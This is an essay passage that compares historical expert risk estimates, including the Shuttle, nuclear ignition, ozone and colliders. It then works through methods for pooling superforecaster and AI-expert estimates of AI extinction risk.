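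The 1957 poll did far worse. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactive material. If the chance of such a release had been one in a million per reactor-year, the chance of two or more in 15,000 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 9,000. The comparison is rough because the poll concerned early American designs, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Surveys that ask AI researchers for one overall probability are much more like the poll than like the 1975 calculation.

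### One in 100,000 or one in 100

NASA lost the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated, and wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

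The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two: Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If each flight has the same chance *p* of disaster, the chance of at least two losses is:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹³⁵ − 135*p*(1 − *p*)¹³⁴

With the managers' figure, this comes to about 0.0000009, or roughly one in a million. With the engineers' figure, it is 39%.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the managers, because Feynman interviewed the engineers after Challenger, when almost anyone would have become more pessimistic. A fairer test leaves out Challenger and the 24 flights before it. One shuttle was lost in the remaining 110 flights. The chance of at least one loss was 67% on the engineers' figure and about 1 in 900 on the managers', so the engineers' estimate still fits the record much better.

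The engineers did not all agree, however. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines alone would cause a failure:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure from the main engines |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

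The managers estimated the same risk for the engines as for the whole Shuttle, which would make sense only if the boosters, fuel tank and everything else carried almost no risk. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines best, but they worked for the company that sold them, and their estimate was about a thirtieth of Marshall's.

We can't tell from the flight record who was right about the engines, because engine failure never destroyed a Shuttle. If the chance of such a loss was 1 in 300 per flight, there was a 64% chance of 135 flights without one. At 2 in 100 per flight, there was only about a 7% chance, so the highest estimate, the upper end of the independent engineer's range, was probably too high.

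### Even the engineers were too optimistic

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights to estimate the risk of the earlier ones. Benjamin and colleagues report the results as a 1-in-12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight and about 1 in 10 on later flights before Challenger. A newspaper account from earlier that year, quoted by collectSPACE, instead gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

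If the retrospective figures are right, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about ten times too low for the early flights. The retrospective figures may be somewhat high, because if they were right, NASA had only about an 8% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely, though it may simply have been lucky.

Hamlin found that the risk barely fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It dropped after accidents revealed them, and by the end of the programme it was almost ten times lower than at the start. It also rose at times. According to Benjamin and colleagues, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a government directive. More debris then hit the Shuttle during launch, and the total risk went up by about 80%. Columbia was lost after a piece of foam punctured its wing.

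Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a careful formal analysis done just before the Challenger accident would have understated the risk by a factor of about five, which implies a figure near 1 in 50. That is more accurate than the engineers' estimate and far more accurate than the managers'. Actual analyses varied widely. One early study by Weatherwax gave 1 in 35, while another by Wiggins gave between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. In 1998, five years before NASA lost Columbia, a limited analysis gave 1 in 234.

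### Why the managers were so far out

Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of success and keep the money coming, or may have believed it because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. Either explanation would make the people responsible for a programme a worse source of risk estimates than the people who work on the hardware.

The managers also misread the successful flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on several flights before Challenger. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in tests, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the design had failed in a way nobody understood. The safe flights were also very weak evidence of low risk, because even if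 each flight had a 1 in 100 risk of failure, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 would all succeed.

One of the best estimates came from a simple base rate. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24. After allowing for early design faults and extra care, Feynman thought a rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible for each of the Shuttle's two boosters. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which treated the importance of avoiding an accident as evidence that one was unlikely.

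A superforecaster would probably have started, as Ullian did, with the record of those 2,900 flights. The Shuttle case therefore supports using base rates as well as the judgement of people close to the hardware, but AI has no comparable record. We also can't assume that AI executives are more complacent than their staff, since some of their own employees describe them as more worried than junior employees. The evidence that managers and engineers judge risk differently comes only from the Shuttle programme, because the reactor record doesn't test this.

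Both cases are also famous because of their accidents. Commissions don't investigate why a technology turned out safer than its builders expected, so these two examples can't show how often official risk estimates are too low.

Launch vehicles provide a broader sample. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, report that new rockets have failed much more often on early flights than formal analysis predicted, because analysts usually model a mature vehicle whose early faults have been fixed. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the initial risk was about ten times what known dangers implied for the Soviet Soyuz family and about three times for the American Atlas. The two figures hardly differed for Delta, because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that kept failing. An AI company's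 safety estimate likewise deserves more trust for a small change to a system people have used for years than for a model with abilities nobody has seen before.

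## Warnings by scientists and outsiders about earlier technologies

Engineers could check their estimates for reactors and the Shuttle against a record of failures, but scientists who fear a technology that nobody has built yet have no such record, and neither do people who forecast AI catastrophe. The closest available test of such forecasts is the accuracy of earlier warnings of this kind and of the reassurances other experts gave in reply.

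### Rutherford and Szilard, 1933

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in England that experiments had shown hopes of releasing nuclear energy were "moonshine", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933).

Rutherford knew as much about nuclear physics as anyone, and he had good reasons to doubt that it would produce useful power. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them, and most of the protons missed, so the beam used far more energy than the reactions released. He was right about that method but wrong to doubt that any other would ever produce useful power.

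Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. He had no job and had never worked in nuclear physics. He later recalled that, as he crossed a street, it occurred to him that some element might release two neutrons whenever one neutron split its nucleus, and each of those could split another nucleus. After 80 doublings, the reaction would be splitting about 10²⁴ nuclei at once, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

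Szilard was right about the principle of a nuclear chain reaction but wrong about most of the details. He first thought beryllium might sustain one, partly because other scientists had published the wrong mass for helium. The patent he filed in 1934 relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. He wanted £2,000 to test every element, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise it but failed. A careful forecaster who read the patent would have had good reason to ignore it.

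German chemists discovered in late 1938 that uranium nuclei split. Even then, the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi objected that 10% was not remote. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* recounts the exchange on the If Anyone Builds It website, whose authors campaign against building superintelligent AI. Fermi produced the first controlled chain reaction in 1942, and the first atomic bomb exploded less than 12 years after Rutherford's speech.

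Rutherford knew what existing methods could do, but very little about methods nobody had found. An AI researcher who says that today's techniques can't produce a dangerous system could likewise be right about those techniques but know little about future ones. But people remember Szilard, like Arrhenius, because he was right, so his case is weak support for believing every outsider with an alarming idea.

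### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might destroy the world. The bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and perhaps spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, took the worry to Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. Secrecy kept outsiders from joining the discussion.

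Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, was the first to calculate whether an atomic bomb could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller and two colleagues set out a fuller calculation in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They divided the rate at which hot air would lose energy as radiation by the rate at which fusion would produce it, and called the result the safety factor. As long as it stayed above 1, the reaction would die out.

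Teller's group deliberately exaggerated the danger in their calculation, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, a minimum it reached at around 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, note that a real explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, where fusion is very unlikely. In the 1950s, physicists measured the reaction with a specially built accelerator and found it even less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

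The participants' confidence before the test is harder to establish. Bethe told Horgan he had been completely certain. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured the reaction, so the physicists couldn't strictly call ignition impossible. Even the 1946 report ended by calling further work "highly desirable".

In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported a conversation in which Compton called ignition "the ultimate catastrophe", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of ignition had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

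Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, looked for the calculation behind this number and found none. The 1946 report contains no probability and no way to derive one. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, he suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because he seems never to have corrected her. If so, Compton was willing to accept a risk equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive.

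The energy comparison, which other physicists could check step by step, gave the physicists good reason to go ahead, and Compton's number did not strengthen that reason. Anyone who hears that an AI company's leaders accept a certain level of risk should likewise ask whether there is a calculation behind it.

A checkable calculation can still be wrong. On 1 March 1954, Los Alamos scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to release 4 to 8 megatons. It released 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the physics but left out of their model a lithium-7 reaction that supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Scientists from the same laboratory had been right about the atmosphere, and they knew that the stakes were high both times.

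### Gene splicing and the biologists who stopped

The best-known warning from insiders about their own work came from biology. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different species (recombinant DNA). Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. They admitted that they were worried about a potential risk that nobody had demonstrated.

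About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that matched the suspected danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules the next year. Some people wanted stricter limits. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned that nobody could take back a new form of life, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier research there for several months. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause, later decided the alarm was a mistake.

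Researchers then tested the danger by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The US National Institutes of Health began to loosen its rules on recombinant DNA research in the late 1970s. Thousands of laboratories have since done recombinant DNA experiments under light precautions, and no known epidemic has resulted.

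This is a convincing case of excessive alarm because the safety record remained good after the rules loosened. If the record had covered only the period of strict rules, nobody could have told whether the rules had prevented a disaster or whether there had been no danger. The biologists overestimated the risk, but the delay was short and they used it to collect evidence. The record covers the ordinary experiments that worried people in 1974, and is much weaker evidence about the risk of someone deliberately engineering a dangerous virus.

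### Ozone and the shrinking forecast

A month before Berg's letter, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so Molina and Rowland argued that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could then destroy tens of thousands of molecules of ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Molina and Rowland based their warning on laboratory chemistry and reasoning, without any measurements of ozone loss.

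CFC manufacturers, the insiders in this case, resisted the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest, called the theory unproven and said it would stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs harmed health. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but their other uses kept growing.

Official forecasts of ozone loss then fell. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs eventually to destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984, its estimate was 2–4%, so anyone who relied on the best available expertise would have become less worried. In 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third.

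No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. The models left out reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles, which release chlorine in an active form during the polar spring. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, and DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

Molina and Rowland were right about the mechanism but did not foresee where the worst damage would occur or how fast. The ozone forecasts and the Castle Bravo estimate were careful calculations that came out much too low because each left out a reaction. The manufacturers' doubts suited their interests, but by 1984 scientists were also lowering their estimates of ozone loss, so distrust of industry alone would not have exposed the error.

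These cases don't favour one group. The leading insider was wrong about nuclear energy. Insiders correctly concluded that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they overestimated the danger of gene splicing. Academics outside the industry were right about ozone.

### Attempts to count false alarms

Four other stories could make scientists look much wiser or more foolish. A few researchers have tried to count cases instead. In 2001, the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of cases in which governments had ignored warnings that proved right. According to Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the first volume's editors also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions but received none they considered suitable.

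Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to find regulations that somebody had called a false alarm. They found 88 and accepted only four:

- the US mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976
- a US warning label for saccharin, an artificial sweetener
- American regulators' reluctance to allow irradiated food
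- a 1971 US decision to plant extra maize for fear of a crop disease

About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and for another third the evidence was still unclear. The rest included alarms that no government had acted on.

The researchers collected 88 accusations of false alarm, not a sample of warnings, so the four they confirmed, about 5%, don't show how often warnings prove false. Their test was also demanding. A government had to have acted on the warning, and later evidence had to give at least 67% confidence that the danger did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism didn't count because no government had restricted the vaccine, though it should count for anyone deciding whose warnings to believe. If all the unclear cases proved harmless, the total would rise from four to about 33.

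Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers were too quick to call a risk real. In some cases they treated a disputed statistical association as proof of cause, or an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence that the harm was real. Cox argued that such criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as real.

Hansen and colleagues concluded that worry about false alarms was not a reasonable argument against precaution, but their count is too weak to support that. It does suggest that people who compile lists of false alarms often include dangers that were real or unresolved, though Cox's objections weaken even this finding.

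### False alarms, successful precautions and missing disasters

A warning can prove false even when acting on it was sensible. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the deadly virus of 1918, and one died. Hansen and Tickner recount that every new strain until then had led to a major epidemic. The US government set aside $135 million to vaccinate everyone. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths.

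The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all of a similar loss, the programme would have been worth its $135 million budget at any chance of a pandemic above about 3.5%. This calculation ignores the harm the vaccine did. It also ignores a smaller first step that one adviser had suggested, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. But the absence of a pandemic that winter doesn't show that the officials' estimate of the risk was wrong.

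A precaution that works can look like a false alarm. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and other cured meats, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. US regulators still allowed nitrites, because they prevent botulism, but cut the permitted amount in 1978 and required additives that block the harmful reaction. The average amount left in cured meat eventually fell by four-fifths. Critics later called the episode one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. The absence of a disaster couldn't prove them right, because the food had changed. If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, people could likewise argue over whether the warnings were unfounded or the restrictions worked.

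The historical record also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Suppose the inhabitants of 1,000 planets invented the same dangerous technology, which had a 50% chance of killing everyone on each planet. Historians on about 500 planets would later write that the warnings were exaggerated, and the other planets would have no historians. If the chance were 1%, the surviving historians would write the same thing. Humanity's record of zero extinctions therefore can't show by itself that warnings of extinction are usually wrong.

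Smaller disasters leave survivors who can record them, so Ord and colleagues, like Harford, would check forecasts of catastrophe against lesser accidents.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Physicists assessing particle colliders had to deal with the gap in the record and the possibility of a missing step. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon.

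One group at first badly misdescribed the risk that the collider would destroy the Earth. Kent notes that it called a limit of about 1 in 10,000 a "comfortable margin of error". With 6 billion people alive, a risk that high would be equivalent to 600,000 expected deaths. The figure was an upper limit, not an estimate, and the group thought that theory alone made disaster extremely unlikely. It withdrew the description after Kent complained. He understood that the government had approved the collider based partly on the original version.

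Ord and colleagues apply their point about faulty reasoning to a second safety study of the same collider. They write the overall risk as:

chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

That study put the chance of disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. If the chance of disaster were one in a million when the argument failed, this would add 3 in a billion to the risk, more than the limit the study had calculated.

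An error rate of that size is plausible. One analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because no one would be alive to observe a planet that had been destroyed. They corrected the argument with evidence about when planets formed, which made it more reassuring than the original and put the limit on the risk below one in a trillion per year.

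*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at CERN, the European laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the machine would create a disastrous black hole. The paper criticizes this figure on the grounds that no chain of human reasoning is that reliable.

Scientists can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed safety argument by offering several independent ones. In its safety case, CERN argued that microscopic black holes should evaporate, that any remaining ones would need an unlikely combination of properties to be dangerous, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million.

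One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to do that, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. By contrast, people have proposed ways that colliders and AI could cause a catastrophe.

The adjustment affects low estimates of AI risk much more than moderate ones. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that puts AI-caused extinction at 0.38%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and would say 5% in that case:

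0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.84%

The same doubt raises an estimate of 3% only to 3.2%, so the higher estimate goes from eight times the lower one to less than four times. It would lower an estimate of 90% to 81.5%.

A superforecaster could fairly reply that 0.38% is an overall judgement that already allows for mistakes, unlike a physicist's calculation. Adjusting the 0.38% for mistakes again would count the same doubt twice. The adjustment is needed when someone has reached a low figure only by multiplying together the chances of several steps, so a policymaker has to find out how the forecaster arrived at the number.

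## Combining the estimates instead of choosing one

A policymaker who knows how superforecasters and AI experts reached their numbers may still not know which group to believe. They can still make a decision by averaging the two estimates, weighting each by how likely that group seems to be right. For example, Clancy's 3 to 1 odds that the superforecasters are right translate to weights of 75% on their estimate and 25% on the experts'.

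Combining forecasts also often makes them more accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results for the 2022 tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy far more than picking the best group would have. Each group's median probably already includes much of that gain, so pooling the two medians would add less.

### Two ways to average

The simplest method is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities:

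p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

The tournament's median estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Weighting them equally gives 0.5 × 0.38% + 0.5 × 3% = 1.69%.

The main alternative, the geometric mean of odds, starts by turning each probability into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It then raises each source's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

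pooled odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × (odds₂)^w₂

The superforecasters' 0.38% corresponds to odds of 0.003814, and the experts' 3% to odds of 0.03093. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of their product, 0.01086, or a probability of about 1.07%.

| Sources and weights | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and experts, equal weights | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| Superforecasters and experts, 3 to 1 | 1.04% | 0.64% |
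| The 3 to 1 mix with nine-tenths of the weight, a 25% estimate with one-tenth | 3.4% | 0.95% |

The 25% in the last row could be Dario Amodei's estimate. It has a tenth of the weight but contributes 2.5 of the linear pool's 3.4 percentage points. The result is also hard to interpret, because the outcome Amodei describes is much vaguer than the tournament's and has no date. An analyst who wants to include an insider would do better to use Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for AI killing all humans within a decade. At one-tenth weight, that would raise the linear pool from 1.04% to at least 1.9%.

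Very low estimates can similarly dominate the geometric mean. Some superforecasters answered exactly zero, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Using each group's median avoids this problem but ignores how high the highest answers are. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave between 3% and 12%, so their mean was at least 3.75%. An analyst who believes in averaging probabilities could reasonably start with that mean instead of the 3% median.

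### Which average suits a decision

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool for cases where one source is right, the others add nothing useful, and the analyst can't tell which one is right. If the superforecasters have a 75% chance of being right and the experts 25%, the ordinary rules of probability give 1.04%, the same as the linear pool.

The geometric mean makes more sense when each source has evidence and the more extreme estimates reflect more of it. A reader of the post simulated forecasters who watched the same evidence build up but stopped at different times. Those who watched longer tended to give more extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean did better than the linear pool because it gave those forecasts more influence. The same reader noted that the geometric mean also does better on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus.

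It's less clear which estimate of AI risk is based on more evidence. The post describes two experts predicting the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every sequence the same chance, about 1 in a million, while the other gives a particular sequence 10%. The second expert claims to know something about the coin, even though 10% is the less extreme number. If a careful person would say 0.38% after finding little reason to depart from a low base rate, the experts who say 3% may likewise know more, or at least claim to.

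Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, mention another argument for geometric averaging: it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose a discovery is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. The equally weighted geometric mean rises from 1.07% to 9.8%, whether the analyst updates the pooled figure or updates each source before pooling. The linear pool gives 14.7% if the analyst updates the pooled figure, but 13.6% if the analyst updates each source first. However, the experts had thought such a discovery more likely than the superforecasters had, so they now deserve slightly more weight, about 55%, and with that weight both methods give 14.7%.

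The linear pool is usually better for decisions about expected loss. Expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability, so if there is a 25% chance that the experts are right, the total should include a quarter of the deaths implied by their estimate, however low the other estimate is. If the superforecasters had said one in a billion, an equally weighted linear pool would still give 1.5%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.0006%. The geometric mean has done well on ordinary Metaculus questions, but that doesn't establish that it has a better record on rare disasters. If it did, that would be a good reason to use it in cost-benefit analysis too.

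A single foolish source can distort the linear pool, though. Another reader of the post imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The linear pool is about 1%, which makes a cheap ticket look like a bargain. An analyst who uses it has to decide which sources are credible before averaging them. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of these methods, evaluates them partly by the practical goals they might meet. Someone who wants a good forecasting score may reasonably choose a different method from someone setting a budget.

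### How much trust in the experts would change the decision

A policymaker doesn't need exact weights to use a pool. Take a policy that is worth its cost only if the risk of extinction exceeds 1%. If *w* is the weight on the experts, the linear pool reaches 1% when:

3*w* + 0.38(1 − *w*) = 1

*w* = (1 − 0.38) ÷ (3 − 0.38) ≈ 24%

The policymaker only has to decide whether the experts deserve more than 24% of the weight. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

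| Policy is worth its cost above a risk of | Weight on experts needed, linear pool | Weight on experts needed, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 13% |
| 1% | 24% | 47% |
| 1.25% | 33% | 57% |
| 2% | 62% | 80% |

Clancy gives the experts' estimate a 25% weight. With that weight, the policy with the 1% threshold barely passes on the linear pool and clearly fails on the geometric mean. Small changes to the inputs can also change the linear pool's result. If the experts' figure were 2.8% instead of 3%, the linear pool would drop to 0.99% and the policy would fail.

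### Weights from test questions

Clancy chose his odds by judgement. Roger Cooke, then at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which calculates each expert's weight from their performance. Analysts have used it for volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and food-borne disease, where people must make decisions before better data are available.

Besides the questions that matter, each expert answers perhaps ten test questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon, but the expert doesn't. For each quantity, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The analyst then calculates two scores:

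- **Calibration** measures how plausible the expert's results would be if the stated probabilities were right. The truth should fall outside the low-to-high range about once in ten questions. An expert for whom this happens seven times gets a score close to zero, because the chance of seven or more misses is only about 1 in 110,000.
- **Informativeness** measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. Someone who says that a city has between ten and a billion inhabitants will be right but not useful.

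The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, usually gives no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cut-off, and takes a weighted average of the remaining estimates (a linear pool).

The method scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison favoured the method, because researchers judged the results on the same questions and by the same measure they had used to set the weights.

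Later studies set the weights on some test questions and checked them on others. The first, by Robert Clemen, found that the classical model beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Of two follow-ups by Lin and Cheng, one found a significant advantage across 28 studies and the other found none in a larger set of 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that these researchers' test was unfair because it removed one question at a time. If one expert always gives heads an 80% chance, another always gives it 20%, and a coin has landed heads and tails equally often, both experts deserve equal weight. But removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail a 32% chance instead of 50%. Removing a head makes the forecast underestimate heads in the same way. Colson and Cooke preferred to set the weights using 80% of the questions,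 and found that the classical model beat equal weights in 26 of 33 newer studies.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) raised the count to 42 of 49. On new questions, the weighted pools were slightly worse calibrated than equally weighted ones, but their ranges were narrower by enough to give them a better combined score. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding overconfidence might still prefer equal weights.

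To test whether experts differ in skill, Cooke and colleagues also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. If differences in performance were only luck, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts judge uncertainty better than others, though it comes from the method's inventor and covers questions with measurable answers.

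The weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, seven experts received all the weight with some choices of test questions and none with others. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions are far too few, because detecting a 0.1 difference in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

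### What weights the tournament implies

The tournament's 38 resolved questions could serve as test questions. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, which suggests roughly equal weights and a linear pool of 1.69%. Equal weights should also lose little accuracy when every source is competent. In a test on panels of language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and that Cooke's weights helped most after unreliable models were added.

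But the classical model uses test questions from the same field as the target, and the experts did better on the four AI results. Someone who started with Clancy's 3 to 1 odds and treated these results as independent would move almost all the weight to the experts, which would raise the linear pool to about 2.9%.

But the four results had a common cause. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that when one surprise affects many answers, a well-calibrated expert can look bad on all of them. In its simulations, the usual test wrongly rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 related questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

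A cautious analyst could count the four AI results as a single result, which the experts thought about 2.5 times as likely as the superforecasters did. That would reduce 3:1 odds in the superforecasters' favour to about 1.2:1, and raise the linear pool from 1.04% to 1.6%. So both the overall scores and the AI results support giving the experts nearly half the weight or more, but only weakly, because participants' accuracy showed no link with their estimates of long-range risk.

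### When the sources share evidence

Averaging always gives a figure between the two estimates, but the right answer can lie outside that range. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence and each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by 3 to 1, which combines to 9 to 1, so the combined estimate should be 10%.

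The same arithmetic could raise or lower an estimate of AI risk, depending on where the two groups started. If they had reached 0.38% and 3% through entirely separate evidence, the combined estimate would be about 10.5% if both had started at 0.1%, but about 0.1% if both had started at 10%. Nobody knows where participants started. Their evidence was also far from separate, because they had spent months reading the same arguments, so multiplying the strength of each group's evidence would count much of it twice.

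Shared evidence is also a reason not to push a pooled forecast towards 0 or 1, as the Good Judgment Project's algorithm did with its geopolitical forecasts. That adjustment can help when each forecaster knows something different. Raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.5, a modest adjustment, would lower the geometric mean from 1.07% to 0.11%, less than a third of the superforecasters' estimate.

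The exchange of arguments during the tournament could also have changed what the weights mean. The experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. If they simply moved towards the superforecasters' initial 0.5%, their final answer would be 55% superforecaster opinion, and an equal-weight pool would give the superforecasters' view about 77% of the weight. Pooling the first private forecasts avoids this and gives 3.25%, nearly twice the 1.69% from pooling the final ones. But if the experts moved because they had heard good arguments, the earlier forecasts are worse. Clancy prefers the final forecasts because by then the experts had been able to tell the superforecasters about dangers they might have missed.

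Adding a source to an average can give an existing view more weight without adding new information. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the equally weighted average of the superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12% is about 7.1%. Including the 12.3% from the Forecasting Research Institute's four AI models as a third source, with equal weight, raises the average to 8.8%. If those models were mostly repeating published expert estimates, the experts' view would have two-thirds of the weight.

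### Giving the result under each source

Clancy calculated the effects of faster science separately for each group and declined to combine the results, although he had already chosen his odds. He saw his model as closer to a thought experiment than a tested description of the world, and was reluctant to extrapolate so far beyond historical experience. He recommended pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

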